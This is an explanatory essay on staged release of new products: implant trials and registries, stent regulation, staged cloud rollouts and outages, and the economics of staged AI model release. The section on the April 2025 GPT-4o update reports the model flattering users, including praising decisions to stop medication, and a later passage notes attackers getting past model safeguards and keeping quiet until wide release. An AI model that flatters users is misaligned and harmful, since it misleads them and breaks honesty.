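A patient can't try out an artificial hip and return it, as a hospital can with a records system. For implants, the small-scale trial that matters most is the maker's own. The maker can give a new design to a few closely measured patients first, or sell it to every surgeon who wants it. National registries follow implant patients for a decade or more, so the evidence on the results of each choice is unusually good.

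### Approval by resemblance

Many devices reach patients without a trial of their own. In the United States, a maker can get clearance by claiming that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market, with the same intended use and technological characteristics. This route usually requires no clinical data and is faster and cheaper than the full approval process for new high-risk devices (Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues, 2025, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*). In a random sample of 1,000 devices that took this route, only 17.5 percent had any published research.

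The rule is reasonable for one small change. A company that reshapes the handle of a surgical clamp shouldn't have to prove again that clamps work. But the predicate may also have reached the market because it resembled an earlier device. If each new hip implant wears 10 percent faster than the one before, each change looks minor, but the eighth new version wears more than twice as fast as the original. Damkjær and colleagues describe surgical meshes linked by branching chains of similarity claims. They also report that 4.3 percent of devices cleared this way had a predicate that was under recall at the time.

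In Europe, device makers submit their evidence to private certification companies called notified bodies, whose reports are confidential. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 641 studies of 114 high-risk devices for an EU-funded project. None of the orthopaedic studies had been published when the devices were approved. The EU tightened its rules in 2017, but makers can still sell a high-risk device there without a prior clinical study.

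### Phased introduction step by step

*Phased introduction* tests a new implant in small groups of patients before general sale. Laboratory machines first load and flex the implant to test how it wears. The first patients then join a small study, which usually lasts two years. If the implant does well, a larger study compares it with an established one. After general sale, a registry records which patients need a *revision*, a repeat operation to replace parts of the implant.

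An implant can take ten years to work loose, which is too long for a small study to wait, so surgeons measure how far it moves in the bone using *radiostereometric analysis* (RSA). They place tiny metal beads in the bone, and often in the implant, then take X-rays from two angles at once and calculate the beads' positions in three dimensions. In the knee trial behind *Marker-based versus model-based radiostereometric analysis of total knee arthroplasty migration*, the beads were 0.8 millimetres across, and patients had X-rays the day after surgery and again after three months, one year and two years.

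*Migration of all-polyethylene compared with metal-backed tibial components* compared 29 knee replacements that had an all-plastic lower part with 30 that had a metal-backed one. Over two years, the metal-backed parts moved 0.81 millimetres on average and the plastic ones 0.61. The method was precise to about a tenth of a millimetre, so 59 patients were enough to show a difference. Some movement in the first year is normal while the implant settles. Under a common rule, an implant counts as loose if it moves another 0.2 millimetres or more in the second year. *Peri-apatite coating decreases uncemented tibial component migration* used this rule.

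The Dutch Orthopaedic Society required radiostereometric analysis (RSA) studies of any new hip before larger trials, as Valstar, Kaptein and Nelissen (2012) report in *Radiostereometry and new prostheses*. Later stages need many more patients. Experts advising EU regulators estimated that a coronary stent study needs 150 to 300 patients if it measures a substitute for the clinical outcome, as RSA does, and 1,500 to 3,000 if it counts clinical events.

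### The DePuy ASR hip

In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), a hip implant in which metal moves against metal. One version resurfaced the patient's own hip bone and the other replaced the whole joint. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014) report in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* that both versions reached the European market as substantially equivalent to an existing implant.

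There was some reason for optimism, because surgeons had needed to revise only one of 440 Birmingham hips, an earlier resurfacing design, over an average of 3.3 years. But when Wyness, Vale and colleagues (2004), in *The effectiveness of metal on metal hip resurfacing*, searched for studies of resurfacing in general published before 2002, they found little data and only short-term results.

The Australian joint registry reported high revision rates for DePuy's ASR hip implant in 2007, and surgeons began presenting similar findings at British conferences in 2008. In 2009 the registry for England and Wales reported that 7.5 percent of ASR resurfacing hips had needed revision within three years. The British benchmark was 10 percent in ten years, or about 3 percent in three years. DePuy first advised surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. It withdrew the ASR in Australia at the end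 of 2009 and worldwide on 26 August 2010, after surgeons had implanted almost 100,000. If the British rate held for all of them, about 4,500 more people needed a second operation within three years than would have at the benchmark rate.

Reito, Lehtovirta and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Lack of evidence* that surgeons' adoption of the ASR had not followed the stepwise introduction that experts proposed. But the usual first step might not have stopped it. When researchers later used RSA on ASR hips, they found acceptable stability. In 19 patients, the part on the thigh bone moved only about 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres in two years, with no significant movement after the first year. The ASR's main problem was wear. Its surfaces shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue, and RSA does not measure that.

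Counting revisions in the same small group would hardly have helped either. Among 30 patients, there was a 90 percent chance that at least one would need a revision within three years, but the chance would have been 60 percent even with a hip that just met the benchmark. A small study that also measured cobalt and chromium in patients' blood might well have detected the wear, because every patient would have provided evidence long before anyone needed another operation.

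A slightly larger second stage would probably have shown that the ASR fell short of the benchmark. With 200 ASR patients, there was nearly a 90 percent chance of 11 or more revisions within three years, against 4 percent for a hip that just met the benchmark. If DePuy had started such a study in 2003, the result would have arrived in about 2007, no earlier than the Australian warning, but only a few hundred people would have had the implant by then.

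The case also shows how slowly people can act on a registry's warning. Sales continued for three years after the first warning, although many British surgeons had already switched to other hips. Wienroth and colleagues argue that the British regulator put commercial interests ahead of patients. The dates support their complaint that it was slow but are weaker evidence of its motive, because it kept most of its deliberations private. DePuy never accepted that the hip was defective and said it had decided to discontinue the ASR because of declining demand.

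### Makers' arguments against trials

In *Specific barriers to the conduct of randomised clinical trials on medical devices*, Neugebauer, Rath and colleagues (2017) collected the reasons device makers give for not running randomised trials and answered them. They worked with a European network that helps researchers run trials, so they had an interest in the conclusion. The 24 articles they found were overviews rather than new evidence.

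Device makers say their products change too quickly for trials. A trial takes two or three years at best, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one being tested. Neugebauer and colleagues reply that researchers can agree beforehand which changes are substantial, and that an old device isn't out of date until a new one has proved better. This approach works only if regulators require every maker to run trials. Otherwise, a company that waits three years for results may lose those years of sales to a rival that didn't wait.

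Surgeons also need practice with a new device, so an early trial may make a good implant look bad. Researchers can analyse the learning period separately, or randomly assign patients to surgeons who already specialise in one device or the other. In one survey, 58 percent of orthopaedic surgeons preferred to take part in the second kind of trial, and 17 percent preferred a conventional one. The results should still include the learning period, because every surgeon who adopts the device will treat some patients while learning to use it.

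Blinding is difficult because a surgeon can see which implant is going in, and a sham operation exposes a patient to risk for no benefit. But the person who judges the outcome usually doesn't need to know which device the patient has.

Delaying a trial until a technique is mature can make the trial pointless. Surgeons adopted keyhole gallbladder removal before anyone had properly compared it with open surgery. Randomised trials years later did not show that the keyhole method was better, but by then it was standard practice.

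The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses an industry estimate of $1.6 million a month for a trial of a high-risk device, which makes a three-year trial about $58 million. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered about $2.47 billion to settle the claims of some 8,000 American ASR patients. On those figures, and ignoring sales lost to delay, a trial would pay for itself if it had more than a 2.3 percent chance of preventing such a settlement. A maker may sincerely believe its own chance of disaster is lower. And 95 percent of the roughly 25,000 device companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, so many could not afford a $58 million trial.

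Competitors also share the benefit of a trial. Suppose a $30 million trial makes surgeons more confident in a type of implant and raises the industry's profits by $75 million. A maker with 30 percent of the market gains only $22.5 million, so it doesn't run the trial, although the industry would come out $45 million ahead. Substantial equivalence makes this worse, because a rival can cite the tested implant as its predicate.

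### How fast new hip parts spread

Surgeons continued to adopt new hip implants rapidly after the ASR. In *Understanding the uptake of new hip replacement implants in the UK*, Penfold, Blom and colleagues (2019) examined 618,393 hip replacements performed in England and Wales between 2008 and early 2017. During that time surgeons began using 68 new cups, which fit into the pelvis, and 72 new stems, which fit into the thigh bone. About 40 percent of surgeons tried at least one of these new parts.

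Surgeons implanted the most popular new cup 5,000 times in its first 1,016 days. A two-year movement study that began recruiting patients at launch would barely have finished by then. Penfold and colleagues concluded that phased introduction was "unlikely to be happening". Some of these parts may have been renamed or slightly modified versions of older ones, or already in use abroad, so the figures probably overstate how many were untested.

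Most new parts had the opposite problem of too few operations spread across too many surgeons. The typical surgeon who tried new cups or stems used them in only three operations, which left little chance to get past the learning period. Surgeons used about a third of the new parts ten times or fewer in total, and ten operations give a registry little evidence about a part. Phased introduction would have concentrated those operations in a few hospitals that measured the results.

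Some British surgeons set up a scheme called Beyond Compliance for the phased introduction of implants. Its website listed eight products in October 2014, whereas surgeons had used 256 brands of hip cups and stems the year before.

### Stents in Europe and the United States

Testing delays good devices as well as bad ones. Grennan and Town tried to work out how much testing is best for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. Between 2004 and 2013, American regulators usually required a large randomised trial to show that a stent was effective, while European certifiers accepted much less evidence. A typical stent had been through trials with 1,313 patients before it entered the American market, compared with 280 for the European stents with published trials. European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both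 markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

European hospitals bought some stents while American trials of them were still under way, and others that never went through such trials. Doctors seem to have been roughly equally uncertain about both groups at first. As results came in, use of the stents in American trials rose and became steadier. Use of the other stents did not, which suggests that doctors learned from the trials and hardly at all from using the stents.

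Grennan and Town then built a model in which a regulator chooses how many months of trials to require beyond the European minimum. Doctors' remaining uncertainty about a stent's quality, σ, follows a simple rule:

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + *T*/*s*²

Here σ₀ is the uncertainty after the European tests, *T* is the number of extra months and *s* measures how noisy a month of trial evidence is. Each month adds the same amount to the left-hand side, so σ itself falls more and more slowly. The model's estimates show the effect:

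| Testing before sale | Uncertainty (σ) | Share of eligible patients who get a stent | Average shortfall in the chosen stent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European minimum | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 more months | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| 18 more months | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| 30 more months | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

The results in the last column arise because doctors tend to pick the stent that looks best, and when they are uncertain, they have often overestimated that stent. Better information also makes doctors more willing to use stents at all, so testing enlarges the market.

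The model balances these gains against the cost of the trials, the delay, and the loss of stents whose makers would no longer find it worthwhile to enter the market. The total benefit to patients and makers was highest with 16 or 17 extra months of trials. American practice was statistically indistinguishable from that optimum. Europe could have gained about 4 to 6 percent by testing more, if it had received no information from American trials.

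In reality, Europe received a good deal of information from the testing that the United States required, much as a manufacturer benefits when a competitor pays for a trial. If the United States had dropped its extra requirements, the benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent. Once Grennan and Town allowed for this free information, Europe's possible gain from more testing shrank to between 1 and 2.7 percent, and they could not rule out that the lower figure was zero.

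The best trial length depends on the product. If trials cost five times as much, the best amount of extra testing is zero in the more pessimistic version of the model. If each month of a trial were five times as informative, the best extra length would fall to about 9 to 12 months and the gain would more than double. Grennan and Town could not estimate what would happen without basic safety tests, because both regions required them, and their model omits the effect of regulation on early research.

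They estimated the largest gains for a policy neither region had. If doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, regulators could drop the additional trials and total benefit would rise by up to 18 percent. That would require linking each stent to the patient's outcome, which nobody did systematically at the time. Promises to study a device after approval are a poor substitute. Damkjær and colleagues report that only about a third of the follow-up studies American regulators ordered had been completed and published eight to ten years later.

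### What happened to 187,743 Dutch knees

If early testing works, patients with tested implants should need fewer revisions. Hasan and colleagues found this in an earlier study, using average figures from several national registries. van der Lelij, Pijls and colleagues (2026), in *The long-term revision risk of RSA-tested and non-RSA-tested TKA implants*, checked it with individual records of 187,743 knee replacements from 2007 to 2016. They counted a knee as tested if researchers had published an RSA study of the same brand, fixed in the same way, before the operation. That gave them 83,638 tested knees and 104,105 untested ones.

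| Major revisions | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause, within 5 years | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Any cause, within 10 years | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Loosening, within 5 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Loosening, within 10 years | 1.8% | 1.4% |

After adjustment for patients' age, sex, diagnosis and general health, the tested knee replacements had a revision rate that was 14 percent lower in the first two years, 14 percent higher between years two and seven, and about twice as high between years seven and ten. The absolute difference at ten years was small, about three patients per thousand.

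RSA can warn of loosening but not of infection or a worn plastic part. This limit can't be the whole explanation, because the tested knees also had more revisions for loosening, which RSA should help to prevent.

Being tested did not mean that an implant had passed. Researchers published an RSA study of the Optetrak knee in 2004, but nobody proposed thresholds for acceptable average movement until 2012. The cemented Optetrak was at risk by those thresholds, and 9.1 percent of cemented Optetraks needed revision within ten years, the highest rate in the tested group. If Optetraks made up only about 5 percent of the tested knees, they would account for the entire gap in ten-year revision rates.

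The Optetrak had also changed. Its maker later recalled plastic inserts produced since 2004 because their bags lacked a layer to keep out oxygen, and oxygen can weaken the plastic and make it wear faster. The surgeons in the RSA study had probably implanted a better product than later patients received under the same name. When van der Lelij and colleagues required an exact match of subtype, coating or cement, and insert type, the gap widened to 4.0 percent against 3.3 percent. Even this matching could not account for the faulty bags, because product codes don't record such defects.

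The implants were also not assigned at random. The patients looked similar in the records, but surgeons who chose tested brands may have differed in skill or in the cases they took on. Dutch surgeons had long reviewed implants' results at annual meetings, so even the untested knees in the Netherlands had been through another kind of screening. Designs that their makers dropped after a bad RSA study never appear in the registry, so the comparison leaves out the revisions prevented by dropping them.

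These problems make the study weak evidence that testing does harm, and van der Lelij and colleagues warn against abandoning RSA. The study is better evidence that a test result alone does not protect patients ten years later. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as failing, and check that the product on sale is still the one that passed.

### Which lessons apply to updated AI models

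An AI lab can change a product without changing its name, much as the Optetrak's maker did. It may retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter, and any of these can make an old test result misleading. As with devices, a new version's similarity to the last one is weak evidence that it works as well. A lab that compares each version only with the one before can miss a slow decline, so it should also compare new versions with a fixed older one.

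AI models are easier to retest than medical devices. Repeating a two-year movement study after every packaging change would be absurd, but a lab can rerun thousands of automated tests on an update within hours, so it has much less excuse for relying on old results. Some questions still take months to study, such as whether people who use a model every day stop checking its answers. On those questions, a lab that replaces its models every few months faces the same objection as device makers, that the product will be gone before the trial ends.

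The RSA studies of the ASR show why it matters what a trial measures. An AI model can score well on accuracy and still have a fault that nobody tested for, and measuring accuracy with more users won't reveal it. An AI fault may also appear only when people look for it. Hip patients don't try to make their implants fail, but some users will work hard to get past a model's safeguards, so the failure rate among cooperative early users can be far lower than the rate after wide release.

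Hosted models have two advantages over implants. A lab can randomly assign users to the old or the new version, which avoids most of the confounding in the Dutch study, though it loses this advantage if it hand-picks the first customers. It can also withdraw an update from everyone at once, while a recalled hip implant stays in the patient until a surgeon removes it. However, withdrawing an update does not undo a cyberattack that the model has already helped with, and a model with open weights is even harder to recall than an implant.

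Labs can also learn from ordinary use much faster than stent makers could, but only about what they can observe. A log shows that a model recommended a dose of medicine, but usually not whether the patient took it or what happened next. The same lack of follow-up data kept European doctors from learning about stents by using them.

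## Cloud services: why operators stage updates and when they skip it

Few makers of hip implants seem to introduce them in phases. Cloud operators, which run software on their own computers for customers to use over the internet, usually release updates in stages, even though no regulator requires it. Yet several large outages since 2024 began with a change that reached every machine almost at once.

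### How a staged rollout works

Suppose an operator runs a photo-storage service on 10,000 servers and wants to update its software. It first installs the new version on 100 servers. Engineers call this first group the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide for engineers, defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change, followed by an evaluation.

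Monitoring software then compares the canary with a control group of servers that still run the old version. If a broken cable elsewhere doubles the errors in both groups, the update isn't the cause. But if each group handles 100,000 requests and the old version fails on 100 of them, more than 150 failures on the new version would suggest a problem with the update, because chance alone would very rarely produce that many. The groups must otherwise be alike. A freshly restarted server is slow until it has loaded common data into memory, so some operators restart the control servers as well.

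If the canary does clearly worse, the software stops the rollout and switches the canary back to the old version. This needs to be automatic because a bad update can spread much faster than engineers can diagnose it. If the canary does well, the operator waits and then updates larger groups, perhaps 5 percent of the servers, then 25 percent, then all of them. In IPS News' *At Amazon, it’s a ‘hands-off’ approach to continuous integration*, the AWS engineer Clare Liguori says "waves" of increasing size strike a good balance between risk and speed. Waiting between waves gives slower faults time to appear, such as a program gradually using up a server's memory.

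Operators can also put new code behind a *feature flag*, a switch that keeps the code off until engineers turn it on for one region or customer at a time. They can undo the change by turning the switch off.

There is little evidence on how much all this helps. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich works for Waze and Chamley for Google Cloud, which helped build the tool they describe.

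### Why operators choose it

A cloud operator has to deal with the consequences of its own bad updates. AWS told NIST, the US standards agency, that AWS customers pay for a highly available service rather than software, and that it therefore builds its systems very differently from software that someone else will run. A vendor whose customers install the product themselves can leave much of the emergency work to them.

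Operators can also reverse an update easily. In the photo-storage example, 9,900 servers still have the old version when the canary fails, so the operator can restore the service in minutes. A staged rollout goes to existing paying customers, who don't have to sign anything, and it delays a new feature by a few days at most.

But the operator doesn't bear the full cost of an outage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. The estimate comes from New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Cloud contracts typically compensate customers with a credit worth part of their monthly bill. A 30 percent credit on a $20,000 bill is $6,000. The operator also loses some reputation and perhaps some customers, but it still has less reason to be careful than its customers would like.

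### Changes that reached everyone at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. It sent new versions of the program's code to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could keep some machines one or two versions behind. But it sent Rapid Response Content, small files that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for, to all customers at once.

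CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released such a file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques. The file made the program examine 21 pieces of information, but the program had only 20. When it tried to read a twenty-first from beyond the end of the list, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier files and tests had accepted any value in the last position, so the program had never needed to read it. An automatic checker approved the new file because it was also designed for 21 pieces of information.

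CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then it had brought down over 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack. Many of them crashed again before they could download the fix, so people had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. About 99 percent of the affected program's usual installations were back online after ten days. A fault that crashed machines this reliably would have shown up in a canary group of a few hundred machines. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, waits after each one, and lets customers decide when and where to accept them.

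According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google Cloud staged the code that failed on 12 June 2025, releasing it region by region. But the faulty part could run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. When Google later added such a policy, it contained blank fields by mistake. The database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the program that checks customers' usage limits crashed in region after region.

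The failure disrupted Google's cloud, office software and security products, and spread to services built on them. Ventrata, a booking-software company, reported on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, that its service was also degraded. Most regions recovered within two hours. Google does not appear to have published how many customers were affected.

The new code had no feature flag. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging, because engineers would have enabled the feature for internal projects first. Google promised to require flags for changes to critical programs and to copy global data gradually, even where the business wanted it everywhere at once.

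Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, had two such outages within three weeks. Every few minutes it sends all its servers a file that helps them tell bots from people. On 18 November 2025, engineers were gradually changing permissions in the database that produces this file (Cloudflare, 2025). The updated part of the database returned duplicate entries, which increased the number of web traffic features listed in the file from the usual 60 or so to more than the limit of 200. This crashed the software that routes traffic.

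The gradual database update made this outage harder to diagnose. Sometimes the file came from an updated part of the database and sometimes from an old one, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The outage disrupted most of the company's core traffic for about three hours and was its worst since 2019.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. It began rolling out a change in stages so that its firewall would inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the increase, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug. Cloudflare (2025) says the outage affected customers accounting for 28 percent of its web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. The company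 had begun reviewing the instant system after the November outage but had not finished replacing it.

It failed again in February 2026. A cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to the service, roughly a quarter of the total. The outage lasted six hours, according to Haranas.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished a programme to prevent repeats of the November and December outages. Most settings changes now go out gradually and reverse automatically if something breaks, and a server that receives an unreadable file keeps using the previous one. On the system that runs customers' own programs, free-plan customers get each change first. This is sensible for the business, but it puts the most risk on the people with the least influence over Cloudflare.

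### Settings, habit and the wish for speed

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all had a careful procedure for new code, but the change that set off each outage counted as something else: a detection file, a policy, a list of features or an off switch. A staged rollout of code tests only the parts that the current settings use, and a new setting can make the program run other parts for the first time, as happened at Google. Settings still seem safer than code because they leave the program as it is.

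Past success also made the fast route look safe. CrowdStrike cited four earlier files of the same type that had worked. Even if each such file had a one-in-five chance of causing a crash, four in a row would work 41 percent of the time. Cloudflare had often used its off switch, but never on that type of rule.

The usual reason for the fast route is security. Attackers change their methods quickly, so Cloudflare says it has to update its bot file often and fast. But most of the changes behind these outages weren't urgent. CrowdStrike's file collected data, Google's policy concerned usage limits, and Cloudflare's November outage began with database permissions. In December, Cloudflare staged the urgent change but used the fast route to turn off a testing tool. The most likely explanation is that a channel built for emergencies was also the most convenient one for everything else. Cloudflare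 later conceded that the ability to deploy changes almost instantly is "rarely necessary".

### How long a security fix should wait

Sometimes the urgency is real. While an operator tests a fix on a small group, attackers can still break into all the other machines. Let *f* be the chance that the update is faulty and *D* the damage to each machine it breaks. Let *h* be the chance per hour that an attacker breaks into a given unprotected machine, *L* the loss from each break-in and *t* the length of the wait in hours. If the wait would reveal the fault, it is worthwhile when

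*f*·*D* > *h*·*L*·*t*

The number of machines doesn't affect the decision, because the risks of a crash and a break-in both apply to every machine outside the first group. Suppose one update in 1,000 would crash every machine it reached, at a cost of $1,000 per machine, and a break-in costs $50,000. Waiting an hour is worthwhile if attackers are breaking into fewer than 20 of every million machines per hour. Waiting a day is worthwhile only if that rate is below one per million per hour.

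The crashes at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare appeared almost at once. In December, Cloudflare's change took one minute to reach the whole network, and automated alerts led staff to declare an incident two minutes later. Pausing for ten minutes after updating 1 percent of the servers would probably have caught the bug while adding very little exposure to attackers. The worst crashes show up in the first few minutes of a staged rollout, while the risk from attackers grows with every hour, so short stages make more sense for urgent fixes than no stages.

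Attacks can rise suddenly once a flaw becomes public. Amazon's security team saw attackers trying to exploit the React flaw within hours of its disclosure. When customers run the software themselves, releasing a fix to a few of them can also trigger attacks, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions and work out what changed. This is less of a problem for a hosted service, since outsiders never see its code.

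*Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that AI is now speeding up the discovery of bugs. If attackers use it as much as defenders do, operators will have less time to test each fix. They will also have more fixes to release, and so more chances to release a faulty one.

### The update that made ChatGPT flattering

A lab that hosts an AI model can stage updates in the same way. OpenAI staged an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The company finished the rollout on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote, including foolish business plans and decisions to stop taking medication.

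OpenAI published an unusually frank explanation a week later. The update combined several changes, one of which trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought these changes had together weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Before the release, it ran automated tests, which looked good, and gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it.

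Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery, and none of the tests that could block a release checked for it. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers from many users than to a vague worry from a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's comparison of the update with the old version worked as intended, but it measured how much people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Testing on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more certain that the update was popular.

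OpenAI reversed the update quickly by the standards of most industries, but not in time to help anyone who had already stopped taking their medication. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because moving so much traffic too quickly could have caused other failures.

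OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to test for flattery and to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it before launch. It kept the promise about testing when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It published flattery scores and reported that, in early measurements, flattery was 69 percent lower for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

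It is much less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise of an alpha phase. It does not appear to have publicly described one for later updates to ChatGPT's main model, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the idea or runs such tests privately. An alpha phase would let testers explain what bothers them, which a thumbs-up button does not. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may be less vulnerable to flattery than a lonely person who talks to the model every night.

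### What a staged rollout cannot catch

Some faults appear only when the whole system is busy. On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft 365 services failed for almost 24 hours. According to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), about 430 million people use Microsoft 365, and users in more than 70 countries reported problems. Some British hospitals cancelled operations.

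Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the bug came from a July update that had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. Microsoft had tested mainly on servers with fewer processor cores, but the bug was worse on newer servers with more cores. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says that three ordinary conditions then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North America was at its busiest. As each server failed, its traffic moved to the others and overloaded them. More than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive within two hours.

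A canary release in July would probably have shown no fault. Operators can partly imitate a busy day by sending a few servers several times their normal traffic, but only if they choose the right servers. The faulty update was months old, so Microsoft couldn't simply switch back to the previous version, and engineers had to write a new fix. The company's planned repairs run into 2027, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

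A rare harm is especially hard to measure if it also occurs with the old version. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, in a test with 100,000 people on each version, about 70 on the old one would show such signs in a week. If the new version raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the difference could easily be due to chance. With a million people on each version, the counts would be 700 and 840, a difference that would be hard to dismiss as chance.

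Deliberate misuse is rarer still. If 50 of a model's users would try to use it for a serious attack, a random 1 percent of all users has only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of them, and that person would also have to try during the few days of the rollout. An attacker who finds a way around the safeguards has good reason to keep quiet until everyone has the update.

Slow harms can look like benefits at first. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students an AI chatbot for maths practice. Students with the ordinary version scored 48 percent higher in practice than those without a chatbot, but 17 percent lower in a later exam taken without it. An operator that compared practice scores for a week would have judged the chatbot a success. It could have caught the problem by keeping a small group without the chatbot for a whole term. This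 takes little effort, but someone must decide in advance what to measure at the end.

Other effects depend on how many people have the product. If 1 percent of job applicants have an AI tool that writes excellent cover letters, they will probably get more interviews. When every applicant has it, employers may stop reading the letters, so nobody gains. Comparing users with non-users during the rollout would show only the early advantage. A lab could learn more by giving the tool to everyone in one city and nobody in another, but this would be slow, and a few cities give much weaker statistical evidence than a million separate users.

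## What a frontier AI lab gains and loses from staged release

When a lab stages an update to a chatbot, most users keep paying for the old version for a few more days. Staging the release of a new model costs the lab more. During a limited preview, it turns away customers who would have paid for the new model, and a rival may release a better one before those customers can buy the lab's.

### The price of a four-week preview

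Suppose a lab has the best model for writing software and expects a rival to match it in *L* weeks. In that time it can earn more than it would by selling only its older models. Call the extra money the lead revenue, and assume that it comes in evenly. If the lab spends the first *W* weeks on a preview that serves a share *s* of demand, it loses this share of the lead revenue:

(1 − *s*)·*W*/*L*

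If a lab's model will be the best available for 26 weeks, a four-week preview that serves a quarter of demand costs the lab about 12 percent of the revenue from that lead (0.75 × 4/26). With a seven-week lead, the loss is 43 percent. If the preview lasts as long as the lead, the lab loses 75 percent, and most customers never get to buy the model while it is the best.

Nobody knows in advance how long a lead will last. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from the spring, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. By autumn the pace looked faster. Google released four models in seven weeks, the last on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Few releases overtake the leader, so a lead probably lasts longer than seven weeks.

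Free alternatives are another limit on staged release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites a July 2026 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

### Rivals, feedback and shareholders

In the formula, the lab loses only a few weeks of sales from a customer who can't buy during the preview. Existing customers will probably wait. PitchBook credits Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 54 percent of the market for coding tools in large companies, and argues that these customers have built it too deeply into their work to leave when a rival's model improves. But a company choosing its first coding agent during the preview may sign a one-year contract with a rival, so a four-week delay can cost the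 lab a year of sales to that company. A preview therefore costs less for a lab that already has most of the customers than for one trying to win them.

A preview also brings in less feedback, but the main loss is variety. A few thousand invited users can expose even fairly rare faults within days, but they are unlikely to include a troubled teenager or a fraudster.

Some questions take longer to answer than any commercial preview lasts. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risks, but complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Makers of medical devices raise the same objection to randomised trials.

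Investors add a different kind of pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at that day's close. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* had calculated that a price of $2 trillion would be about 31 times July's annualised revenue, which implies revenue of some $65 billion a year. If a new model would add a tenth to that, a four-week preview serving 25 percent of demand would forgo about $370 million in revenue. That is about 0.02 percent of the company's value but more than 2 percent of quarterly revenue, enough to make the company miss a forecast.

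Before the listing, Morningstar advised investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In that section, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

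Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. That should give them some protection if shareholders object to a delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason. The company has been listed for just over two weeks, which is too short to see whether its shareholders have changed how it releases models.

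### Why a lab might hold back anyway

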